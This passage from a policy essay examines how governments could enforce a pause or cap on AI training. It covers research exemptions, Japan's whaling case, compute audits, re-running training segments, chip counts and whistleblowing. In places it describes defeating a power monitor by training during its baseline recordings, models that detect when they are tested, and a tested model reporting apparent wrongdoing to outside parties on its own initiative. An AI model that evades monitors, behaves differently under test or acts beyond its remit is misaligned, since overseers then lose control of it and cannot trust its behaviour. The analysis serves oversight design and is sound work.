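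Another team trains a chatbot to admit when it does not know something. This makes the chatbot safer, but customers would also pay more for it, and training it to judge its own answers might make it better at solving problems. This is capabilities work under Dean and Larsen's definition. A company could still do it within a compute cap. Under the MIRI draft, the training would have to stay below the post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP and use only approved techniques if it exceeded 10^22 FLOP.

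A third company trains a general-purpose model on thousands of difficult medical diagnoses and calls it a medical product. Although the subject is narrow, the training may improve the model's reasoning in other fields. Officials could test the model on mathematics and programming before and after the training, and higher scores afterward would show that the project was not narrow. Because that result would come only after the full training, they would be wise to require a small pilot first. A careless decision would do the most damage in a case like this, because the MIRI draft's medical exemption could allow the project to exceed the main ceiling.

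The last company says that it needs a more powerful model to do its safety research. Some companies sincerely hope to automate alignment research, so the request may be honest. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones are more dangerous to create. Dean and Larsen's definition plainly covers training such a model. A halt could hardly exempt it, because every developer could give the same reason for building forbidden models.

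Dean and Larsen warn that companies may misclassify work without deliberately lying. A team that wants more chips has a reason to stress the safety benefits of its project, and its managers have little reason to object. In one of their illustrations, a company under a pacing rule puts 20% of its compute into capabilities and 11% into other research. If half of that other research actually improved capabilities, the true share would be 25.5%. The extra 5.5% would weaken a cap without destroying it, but would be a far bigger problem under a halt. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 5,500 chips doing forbidden work, enough to complete a training run at the MIRI ceiling in about five days.

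Small jobs also matter more under a halt. Westover and Sheffield are not very concerned about how their definition classifies work that takes little computing, which is reasonable if the aim is to limit a large company's total. But Scher cites a study of the advances used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of these advances with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s would do that much computing in less than four days at 40% utilisation, for about $1,750 at 2025 rental prices. A law aimed at research therefore cannot ignore small experiments, although officials are unlikely to find most of them.

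### Checking limits on research

Scher asks how governments could verify a ban on some AI research, whatever the ban covers. Testing an idea at scale takes many chips, which makes it easier to notice. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable models, so a government could identify most of them. But AI systems may soon do most of the research, and a company can copy them at will. Governments would at least face fewer legal objections to monitoring software than to monitoring people.

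Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups, some of which help to prevent violations rather than detect them.

| Group | Mechanisms | Examples | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Several usable now |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, registered research plans, signed statements by staff | Mixed; signed statements are easy |
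| Declared chips | 5 | Reviews of training code, scans of requests to AI models | Least ready |
| Limiting the spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security, limits on releasing model weights | Partial |

A company that claims an exemption has already identified itself, so the mechanisms for declared organisations matter most here. The company could register its plans before starting, which would mainly catch honest mistakes. Registration would also make dishonesty easier to prove, since a company that described one experiment and ran another could not easily claim it had been confused. An AI system could then read the company's code and report relevant findings, such as a new training algorithm, without showing inspectors the rest. Inspectors would need to know that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

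Scher particularly favours checking the training code on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A company might develop a technique on a few hidden chips, but it would need a large cluster to make much use of it. If the technique then appeared in code on monitored chips, inspectors would have evidence of secret research. They could also test new models for abilities that the declared compute and methods do not explain. Finding such abilities would justify an investigation but would not prove secret research, because nobody can reliably predict what a given training run will produce, and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

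The exemption for serving existing models needs its own checks. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not seem capable enough to advance AI research substantially, so inspectors could worry less about how the models were used. Scher now expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement begins. A company could then stop all training and still use its chatbot to invent better training methods. AI companies already scan users' requests for signs that they want help with weapons, and could scan for AI research too, but they would struggle to prove to inspectors that the scan covered everything.

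### Japan's scientific whaling

The best-known research exemption to have undermined a ban is in the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling of 1946. Article VIII lets a government permit its nationals to kill as many whales as it thinks fit "for purposes of scientific research". In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission agreed to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic in 1987, just as it was ending commercial whaling there, and killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 seasons. The institute that ran the programme sold the meat.

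A second programme, JARPA II, began in 2005. Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks each season. The commission's scientific committee could comment on the plan but not block it. Australia sued in 2010, and on March 31, 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the exemption did not cover the programme's permits.

The court accepted that JARPA II could broadly count as scientific research and that selling the meat did not by itself disqualify it. It asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, without trying to decide whether Japanese officials were sincere. It looked at whether Japan had considered non-lethal methods, how it had chosen the number of whales to kill, how many it had actually killed, whether the programme had an end date, what science it had produced and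 whether its researchers had worked with others.

Japan did badly on nearly all of these. It had produced no serious study of whether non-lethal methods could replace more of the killing, and had not properly explained why it needed twice as many minke whales as before. The catch fell from 853 minke whales in the first season to 103 in 2012–13, and Japan took no humpbacks, yet it maintained that the research could still meet its aims. That suggested it had never needed the original numbers. After killing about 3,600 minke whales under the programme, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales and did not address the programme's stated aims.

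The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the next season, but returned in 2015 with a new programme and a quota of 333 minke whales a year. It left the whaling convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

### Applying the court's test to a laboratory

Japan ran JARPA II itself and issued its own permits. A company evading a halt would have to satisfy a regulator with access to its files and the power to stop its work. The test should therefore be easier to apply to a company, unless the law repeats the whaling convention's mistake by letting companies certify their own exemptions.

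Suppose a laboratory gets permission to study how models learn to deceive. It plans to train 60 models using 10^22 FLOP each. But it trains only four of these, plus one model using 5 × 10^24 FLOP, publishes two short papers, and uses the large model to write its software. A regulator could ask why the research required such a large model, whether an existing model would have been enough, and why the laboratory departed from its plan. If the laboratory had no good answers, the regulator could withdraw the exemption without proving that anyone had lied.

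Some of the court's evidence would be less useful here. A laboratory may publish little because its results are secret or its experiments failed. Research plans also change for good reasons, so the law should let a laboratory amend its plan, as long as it does so before the new run starts.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. The court judged JARPA II after nearly nine years of results, but a single forbidden run can finish in days. A regulator would have to apply most of the test before granting permission, when there is no scientific output to examine. It could compensate by approving the work in stages and releasing more compute only after seeing results. It could also require the laboratory to train the model in a supervised facility and delete it afterwards.

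### Would narrow exemptions choke safety research?

Many safety researchers would object that strict rules would obstruct the work the halt is meant to make time for. Alignment methods often involve training a model, and researchers may need capable models to discover how such models go wrong. If every doubtful project counts as capabilities research, some of the best safety ideas will face delays or bans. Researchers may also avoid lawful work near the legal boundary if a misjudgement could send them to prison. Scher acknowledges that poorly designed restrictions could harm legitimate research and that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression.

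The objection is weaker against a cap than against a halt, because under a cap doubtful work can continue as part of the capabilities allowance. A cap may even benefit safety. In the illustration with the 20% share, other research grows from 4% to 11% of the company's compute because chips previously used to improve models become available.

A strict halt would be harder on safety researchers, partly because the simplest rules to enforce make no exception for their work. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to make companies spend all their compute on inference for a time. Researchers could still study existing models but could not train new ones. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautions against concentrating on tools for checking such a rule. Tools that could verify limits on training would be harder to build but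 would allow some training to continue. Neither kind is ready yet. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, which would stop much safety research too.

A halt could avoid some of this harm. The MIRI draft allows small training runs and "controlled" research, and it requires its technical agency to answer researchers' questions about where the boundaries lie. A national law could go further and protect anyone who followed the regulator's written advice. It could also set a deadline, perhaps two weeks, for decisions on small projects. Large training runs should have no such deadline, because a wrongly approved run could do much more harm than a delay.

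## Can auditors verify what a company does with its own computers?

A company that owns its chips has no cloud provider keeping records of its work, so a government enforcing a halt would probably send in auditors. They would have to confirm that the company's account of its known machines is true and that it has no others. Accountants do much the same when they check that the payments in a firm's ledger are real and that the firm has no secret bank account.

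*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checks on declared and undeclared work into two parts each. Checking declared work means confirming that the company's models and their outputs came from the code and data it names, and that all of these obey the rules. Checking for undeclared work means accounting for all the chips' time in known data centres and making sure that no hidden chips exist. Finding hidden chips is mostly a job for investigators with sales records and satellite images. Auditors can do the rest if they are competent and honest and the company cannot fool their instruments.

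### How compute disclosures would work

In a verified compute disclosure, a company regularly reports how it used its compute, and an outside auditor checks the report. Dean and Larsen propose a four-step procedure.

The company first logs every job on its chips. Each entry records the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. An entry for a research job also records the person responsible, the code, the datasets and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. An entry for a customer's request also records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trained on the exchange. The company keeps the text itself unless the customer's contract forbids this, in which case an auditor cannot read what the customer asked the model to do.

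The company then converts its different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. An AI system does part of the sorting and people do the rest. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, which includes spare machines, breakdowns and new equipment that it has not yet started using. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result for a company before and after it accepts a limit on capabilities research:

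| Use of compute | No limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company trains on the exchange | 2% | 1% |
| Serving other customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count towards the limit, so the company cuts its capabilities work from 66% to 20%.

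In the third step, the company publishes these shares, perhaps every two weeks. The report explains the method, lists discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimates the error. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company did not count as capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 5% of the compute in that group really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 79% of the time, and two successive reports would do so 95% of the time. Readers would still have to recognise the project from the company's description.

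Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the report somewhere they can be penalized for lying. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later move the report into financial filings or put it under a law with stronger penalties. SB 53 alone would be a weak deterrent, since the maximum fine for a violation is $1 million. But a formal report might also help inside the company, because a chief executive who has to sign it has a reason to find out whether staff are telling the truth.

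The last step is verification by an outside auditor. Dean and Larsen think the basic procedure would not be robust enough for a slowdown, because the slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. A company might do research on another firm's computers or describe capabilities work as something else. Lifland points out that it might also disguise research as customer use, by doing it on its own public model and bringing the results back inside. It could use a competitor's public model for the same purpose. Auditors would therefore need to know who a company's largest customers are, much as a cloud provider would.

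### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even against a company under heavy pressure to cheat. The disclosures express everything as a share of total compute, so this probably means that up to 6% of the company's compute could be reported in the wrong category. The figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and they published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

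Suppose a company may spend 15% of its compute on capabilities research and reports exactly that. With an error of six percentage points, the true share could be 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows. (If the 6% instead applied to the capabilities figure alone, the true share would be at most 15.9%, and the error would hardly matter.)

At 21%, the company in the example would still have cut its capabilities work by about two-thirds, from 66% of its compute. Obeying the cap would have cut it by about three-quarters. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. Cheating on this scale would presumably take away some of that year, but not most of it. They think even the full year would probably be too short to prevent disaster, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

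Under a halt, a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could use 6% of them to complete nearly three training runs at the MIRI ceiling in the two weeks between reports. Those 6,000 chips would need almost seven years to match the largest runs of 2025. Audits of this accuracy could therefore enforce a halt that applied only to the largest runs, but they would be far too inaccurate to enforce the MIRI draft.

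### Re-running part of the work

To test a log entry, an auditor can repeat some of the work and see whether the result is the same. For a training run, this would go as follows:

1. During the run, the company regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters. It also keeps the code and the exact order of the training data.
2. It calculates a hash of each record and gives the hashes to the auditor at once. A hash is a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the record.
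3. After the run, the auditor picks segments at random. For each one, the company supplies the model as it stood at the start, with the code and data that it used next.
4. The auditor repeats the calculation and compares the result with the model that the company saved at the end of the segment.

The hashes commit the company to its records before it knows which ones the auditor will choose. Without them, it could wait for the auditor's choice and then invent records for those segments alone.

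Sampling makes the method affordable. If 5% of the segments are false, each random choice has a 95% chance of landing on a genuine one. The chance that 60 choices all do so is:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, almost regardless of the run's length. If a run has 10,000 segments, the auditor repeats only 0.6% of the computing.

An auditor needs a larger sample to catch rarer lies. If 1% of the segments are false, checking 60 at random finds a false one only 45% of the time, and the auditor needs to check about 300 to reach 95%. The extra work would be worthwhile under a strict halt, because 1% of the monthly chip-hours of the company with 100,000 chips is enough for a run at the MIRI ceiling.

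The two results will rarely agree exactly, even if the company is honest. Chips round their answers, and they may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. These small differences accumulate over the many calculations in training. An auditor can accept small discrepancies, which leaves some room for cheating, or find a way to make the calculation repeatable. The 2024 paper *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* took the second approach, calculating with extra digits and rounding at agreed points. It obtained identical results on three types of Nvidia chip, but its largest model had 117 million parameters, less than 1/5,000 as many as DeepSeek-V3.

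A successful re-run shows that the company's records are accurate, but the work may still be forbidden. Someone has to read the code and data to find out what they were for. Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, which is how to spot code and data that a company has designed to pass such a test while doing something else.

### Machines missing from the books

Re-running cannot reveal undeclared machines, even if the auditor repeats every calculation the company has declared. The auditor chooses segments from the company's own list, and a hidden cluster has no entries on that list.

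The auditor therefore needs a separate count of the chips, from invoices, serial numbers and visits to the buildings. With that count, the auditor can work out how many chip-hours the log should contain. For 100,000 chips over two weeks:

100,000 × 24 × 14 = 33.6 million chip-hours

If the log adds up to only 31.6 million chip-hours, the company has to explain the other two million. A dishonest company would more likely fill the gap by overstating how long a real job took or by claiming that chips were idle. In Dean and Larsen's example, idle machines account for 7% of compute. That would be about 2.4 million chip-hours here, enough for three runs at the MIRI ceiling.

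Auditors can test a company's claims about how long its jobs took and whether its chips were idle. They can rerun part of a job to learn how long it really takes, and they can use a power meter to check for idle chips, because a busy chip draws several times as much power as an idle one. Together with a count of the chips, these checks make it fairly hard to hide a large training run inside a declared building. Auditors can't apply them to a building they don't know exists.

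Meters also have weaknesses when the company being inspected owns the chips. Kimpson's monitor sets its alarm level from recordings of permitted work, and an operator who trains a model during those recordings can stop the monitor from detecting such training later. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings was enough to hide one kind of training completely. Baker and colleagues suggest making the recordings on the inspector's own chips. The operator could not tamper with those recordings, but they would have to closely match readings from the operator's chips in another building.

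### Six layers of inspection

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check how a company or country uses AI chips. Each could in principle be enough to verify compliance, and a cheater would have to defeat every method in use.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Inspectors may not trust the maker or the owner | Basic versions are common, but not secure enough for this |
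| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned equipment | Under development |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power and similar signals, for comparison with the declared work | Analysis needs separate computers that inspectors trust | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal | Ready |
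| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions in what staff tell them | Some people lie well | Ready |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Outsiders cannot easily check the findings | In use for other purposes |

The three layers that rely on people need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expected that the technical layers could be circumvented until researchers made substantial progress. Several groups have been working on them since. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The current sensors have worked well on single chips, but the technical tools are still not ready to deploy. David (in Somerville) sees them as a way to let data centres reopen after a halt has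 shut them down.

Baker and colleagues' six layers are meant to work against a state determined to hide its work, which is a harder opponent than a private company because it could threaten its citizens or turn inspectors away. But a strict halt is harder to enforce in another respect, because auditors would have to detect smaller projects. Baker and colleagues considered projects that use thousands of chips for several months, while a run at the MIRI ceiling needs about one thousand for a single month.

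### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

All of these methods depend on an auditor who wants to find violations. In most industries, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who reports problems may lose the client, so the arrangement rewards leniency. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

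Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years, no auditor could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and one that filed false reports could lose its licence. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, less than a proper one cost, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

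The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half of them, chosen at random, came under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, which covered their costs and left a modest profit.
- A separate technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
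- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with those of the agency.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the standard. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report, a fall of 23 percentage points. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

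The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although they have some evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

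AI auditors would face the same conflict of interest, and probably a stronger one, since a developer can pay far more than a dye factory. A halt law could copy most of the Gujarat system. The regulator would assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on AI companies. A second team would repeat some of the re-runs and chip counts without warning, and auditors whose results did not match would lose money or their licence. Gujarat's experience under its old rules suggests that licensing and rotating auditors would achieve little without these changes.

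Random assignment of auditors would work less well in AI, because there are only a few leading developers and perhaps equally few firms able to audit them. An auditor might expect to be assigned the same company again, or hope to work there one day. Independent checks would also be harder. In Gujarat, a technician could resample the same chimney a couple of weeks later, but nobody can measure last month's computing unless the company kept honest records of it.

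### What companies have agreed to so far

Six American companies have promised to hire outside auditors. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the White House announced on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

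The accord begins outside auditing but would not verify a halt. The auditors' task is "to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are meant to stop AI models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. None of these commitments requires a company to show how it used its chips, so a company could meet every commitment and still train a model far above the MIRI ceiling. Each company also hires its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. Stan notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

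The companies had four weeks to find their auditors, and the profession barely exists. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is still no accepted standard for a rigorous AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team. Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people most of all, because they can learn as little from a million documents as from none.

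Dario Amodei proposed in September that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the company's own risk staff. That would give the evaluators people to talk to, but Chiodo expects them to befriend the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Moving evaluators regularly between companies might help, though each company would then worry about what they had learned at the last one.

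The shortage of experts may be less severe for compute audits than for the kind of safety audit that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) seeks to make more rigorous. Ordinary accountants can count chips and compare invoices, and competent engineers can repeat a calculation without knowing whether the model is dangerous. But deciding whether a project is really capabilities research takes much scarcer expertise.

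### Trade secrets

Companies have good reason to fear these audits. To re-run part of a training run, an auditor needs the code, some of the data and a copy of the model, which are among a developer's most valuable property. The auditor might sell them or fail to protect them from hackers.

According to Krywko, Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic remove proprietary or security-sensitive material from what its evaluators publish, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any such right concedes too much to the company. A compute audit could avoid most of this dispute. The auditor could see everything but publish little more than whether the company broke the limit, since the public doesn't need to know which training method it used.

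That still requires the company to trust the auditor. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to reduce the trust needed. Network taps record the data going in and out of the company's machines. A separate, physically guarded set of computers then repeats some of the work and releases only a report in a format both sides agreed in advance, so the auditor never needs to take away the code or model. Neither side has to trust any of the digital equipment, because the system relies on repeated calculations, cross-checks and guards.

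Cryptography may eventually do better. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports advances on proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer. A company could use such proofs to show that its chips were serving an approved model while keeping the model's parameters secret. Proving that a company trained a model in a particular way is much harder. In 2024, practical proofs of training existed only for simple statistical methods such as linear regression. Proofs also would not reveal hidden chips, because a company would not produce any for them.

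Designers of these systems often assume that the two sides are rival states. A government auditing its own companies has simpler options. Tax inspectors and bank examiners already read confidential records, and the law punishes them if they leak. Similar rules would probably satisfy a domestic developer as much as anything is likely to. Under the MIRI draft, however, some of an American company's inspectors would come from China. Such rules would not reassure the company then, and the sealed systems would be most useful in that case.

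Auditors also need a way to handle suspicious readings. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that the checks will deter much less if a cheat can explain every anomaly as a malfunction, but that the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as cheating. It recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common, and agreeing on a series of steps that each reveal more information until the cause is clear. An auditor might first ask for the log of one job, then re-run the job, then read its code and question the engineers. Most honest companies would clear up a problem at the first or second step, without having to reveal their most sensitive secrets.

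## Would people inside the company report it?

An auditor can repeat a calculation and count the chips in a building, but the people who ordered the calculation know what it was for, and some of them might tell the authorities. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists whistleblower protections, audits, software and hardware as four ways to check what AI developers do.

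### What insiders know

A power meter may show that a job was training, and a re-run may show that the company recorded it accurately. Neither check would reveal that a manager told staff to label the job "customer evaluation", or that a shell company abroad belongs to a friend of the chief executive. An engineer or accountant with the right email could quickly prove either. Prosecutors would also need such witnesses to prove what the accused knew.

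Baker and colleagues list the people likely to know about each kind of violation. If a company lies about a declared job, the researchers who worked on it and the managers who ordered it would know. If it runs a secret job in a known data centre, some of the people who manage the machines might notice. A hidden data centre involves many more people: builders, guards, maintenance staff, chip and power suppliers, and the finance and legal staff who handled the purchases.

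An employee who doesn't know about a violation may still know a fact that exposes it. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees check the parts of the company's declarations that concern their own work. For example, an engineer who spent March repairing an overloaded cluster would know that a report listing it as idle that month was false.

### How long would a secret last?

Suppose n people know about a forbidden project, and each independently reports it with probability p in a given year. The chance that nobody reports it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one report is:

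1 − (1 − p)^n

| People who know | p = 0.1% a year | p = 1% a year | p = 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 3% | 14% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% | 79% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Frontier projects have been at the large end of this range. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many people who built and ran the data centres. A run at the MIRI ceiling could need far fewer people. If 30 people knew about the run, and each had a 1% yearly chance of reporting it, the chance of a report during a month-long run would be only about 2.5%. Because they would still know about it afterwards, the chance would rise to 78% over five years. Insiders are therefore much more likely to expose a forbidden model after it has been trained than to prevent its training.

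Nobody knows the true value of p, and the 1% figure is only an assumption. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes fitted a similar model to three exposed secrets, including mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. He estimated p at about four in a million per person per year, which would give a yearly chance of about 0.1% that anyone in a group of 300 would reveal the secret. That is probably too low for an AI company, because the model counted the agency's whole staff as sharing the secret, and most of them cannot have known. More than a thousand AI employees have also publicly asked for tools to slow AI down, so some might feel strongly about a forbidden run.

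The model also assumes that people decide independently. If 300 people work in 30 teams of ten, and each team always stays silent or speaks up together, there are only 30 independent decisions, and the chance of a report at p = 1% falls from 95% to 26%. A company can also choose people it trusts. Suppose there is an even chance that it has picked a completely loyal group, and otherwise each member has a 2% chance of reporting. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 1%, but the chance of a report from 300 people is only 50%.

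A company can reduce the number of employees who know about a forbidden training run by dividing up the work. One team might prepare data and another maintain the chips, with only a few managers aware that both jobs serve the run. Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how long staff can keep quiet. As far as the public record shows, no employee told American regulators about the software used to cheat emissions tests until August 2015, about seven years after the first cars with it went on sale there and more than a year after outsiders had measured the pollution.

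### When AI agents do the work

AI agents could reduce the number of people who know about the evasion. AI research now needs both human experts and compute, but Scher points out that it would need only compute once AI systems could do the research themselves. If automation cut the group from 300 people to ten, the yearly chance of a report at p = 1% would fall from 95% to 10%. To restore it to 95%, each of the ten would need a 26% chance of reporting, which no reward programme is likely to achieve.

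Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain: executives, staff who build and maintain data centres, and perhaps human supervisors of the agents. They also suggest a law could require developers to train AI engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A company might remove this behaviour, but whoever removed it would know about the plan and could report it.

AI models can also report wrongdoing. Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4, when testers gave it access to email and told it to act boldly, sometimes reported apparent wrongdoing to the authorities or the press. The testers had invented the wrongdoing, which shows how easily someone could trick an agent into making a false accusation. Copies of the same model also don't provide independent checks, because they share the same training. If the company persuades one copy that the work is legal, it has probably persuaded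 them all. An agent's report would justify checking the job's records, but investigators should confirm it before they shut anything down.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best-known evidence on insiders comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They collected 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first brought each to light. Employees accounted for 17%, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

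Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to report fraud. Under the American False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. The law often applies in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% in the others. The industries differ in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

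These figures cover only frauds that came to light. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same economists, estimates that only about a third do in normal times. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny. The economists based their estimate on the extra frauds that surfaced at those companies. By the earlier deterrence formula, a $20 billion penalty with a one-third chance of detection is barely enough to deter a company from seeking a $10 billion gain. Violations of an AI halt might be detected even less often, because a secret training run, unlike a financial fraud, leaves no published accounts or angry investors.

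The SEC has paid whistleblowers since Congress created its reward programme in 2010. An informant whose tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. Scher puts the total paid at over $2 billion. In the 2023 financial year, the SEC awarded nearly $600 million to 68 people. Because no award can exceed 30%, the penalties behind those awards must have totalled at least $2 billion. The SEC also received more than 18,000 tips that year, or about 270 for every award, so a similar programme for a halt would need enough staff to sort through the tips it received.

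A reward set as a percentage of the fine works only if the authorities collect a large fine. An informant with $2 million in company shares at risk would need them to collect $20 million before a 10% award covered the loss. A shell company may have no assets left by the time of the judgment, which would leave the informant with nothing. A halt law should therefore guarantee a minimum reward from public funds.

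### Leniency for partners who confess

Cartel law offers a way to get companies to report each other. Rivals who secretly fix prices all risk heavy fines, but many governments spare the first to confess and help convict the rest. Each then has to worry that another will confess first. After the US Justice Department made its leniency policy more generous and predictable in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to about one a month.

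In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller studied two decades of American cartel cases. Discoveries rose soon after the 1993 change and later fell below their old level, as expected if the policy first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Miller's model implied that the detection rate rose by about 62% and that companies formed 59% fewer cartels. These estimates depend on the model because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. Steffen Brenner's 2009 study of the European programme found that investigations became about a year and a half shorter, but found no clear sign that the programme deterred cartels.

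A developer that evades a halt alone has no accomplice that could report it. If it depends on a cloud provider, a chip seller or a partner that owns part of its subsidiary, those firms may report it, because they have much less to gain from the evasion. A provider might earn $1.8 million in rent from a run at the MIRI ceiling. If it faced a $100 million fine for knowingly hosting the run, and could avoid the fine by confessing and giving up the rent, it would do better to confess whenever it thought the chance of discovery was above about 2%. The developer, with a model worth billions at stake, would confess only if it thought discovery was far more likely than that.

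The developer should still be able to seek leniency, because a new chief executive or an alarmed board may discover what their predecessors did. Leniency would have to require the company to stop the run, delete the model and hand over its records. Otherwise it could finish the model first and confess afterwards. Employees who took part would need a similar offer, since few people will report a crime if they will go to prison as a result.

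### The law in late 2026

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report to a government agency what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. If a halt became state or federal law, this would cover an employee who reported a forbidden run. SB 53 also protects employees who warn of some dangers that break no law, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes tight limits. The danger must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only staff responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents qualify, and only at developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI ceiling. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained a model that large. Employees at a company with a thousand chips would have only the general law's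 protection.

Neither law protects contractors, whom AI companies often hire for safety testing. LawAI suggests that some long-term, full-time contractors might persuade a court to treat them as employees.

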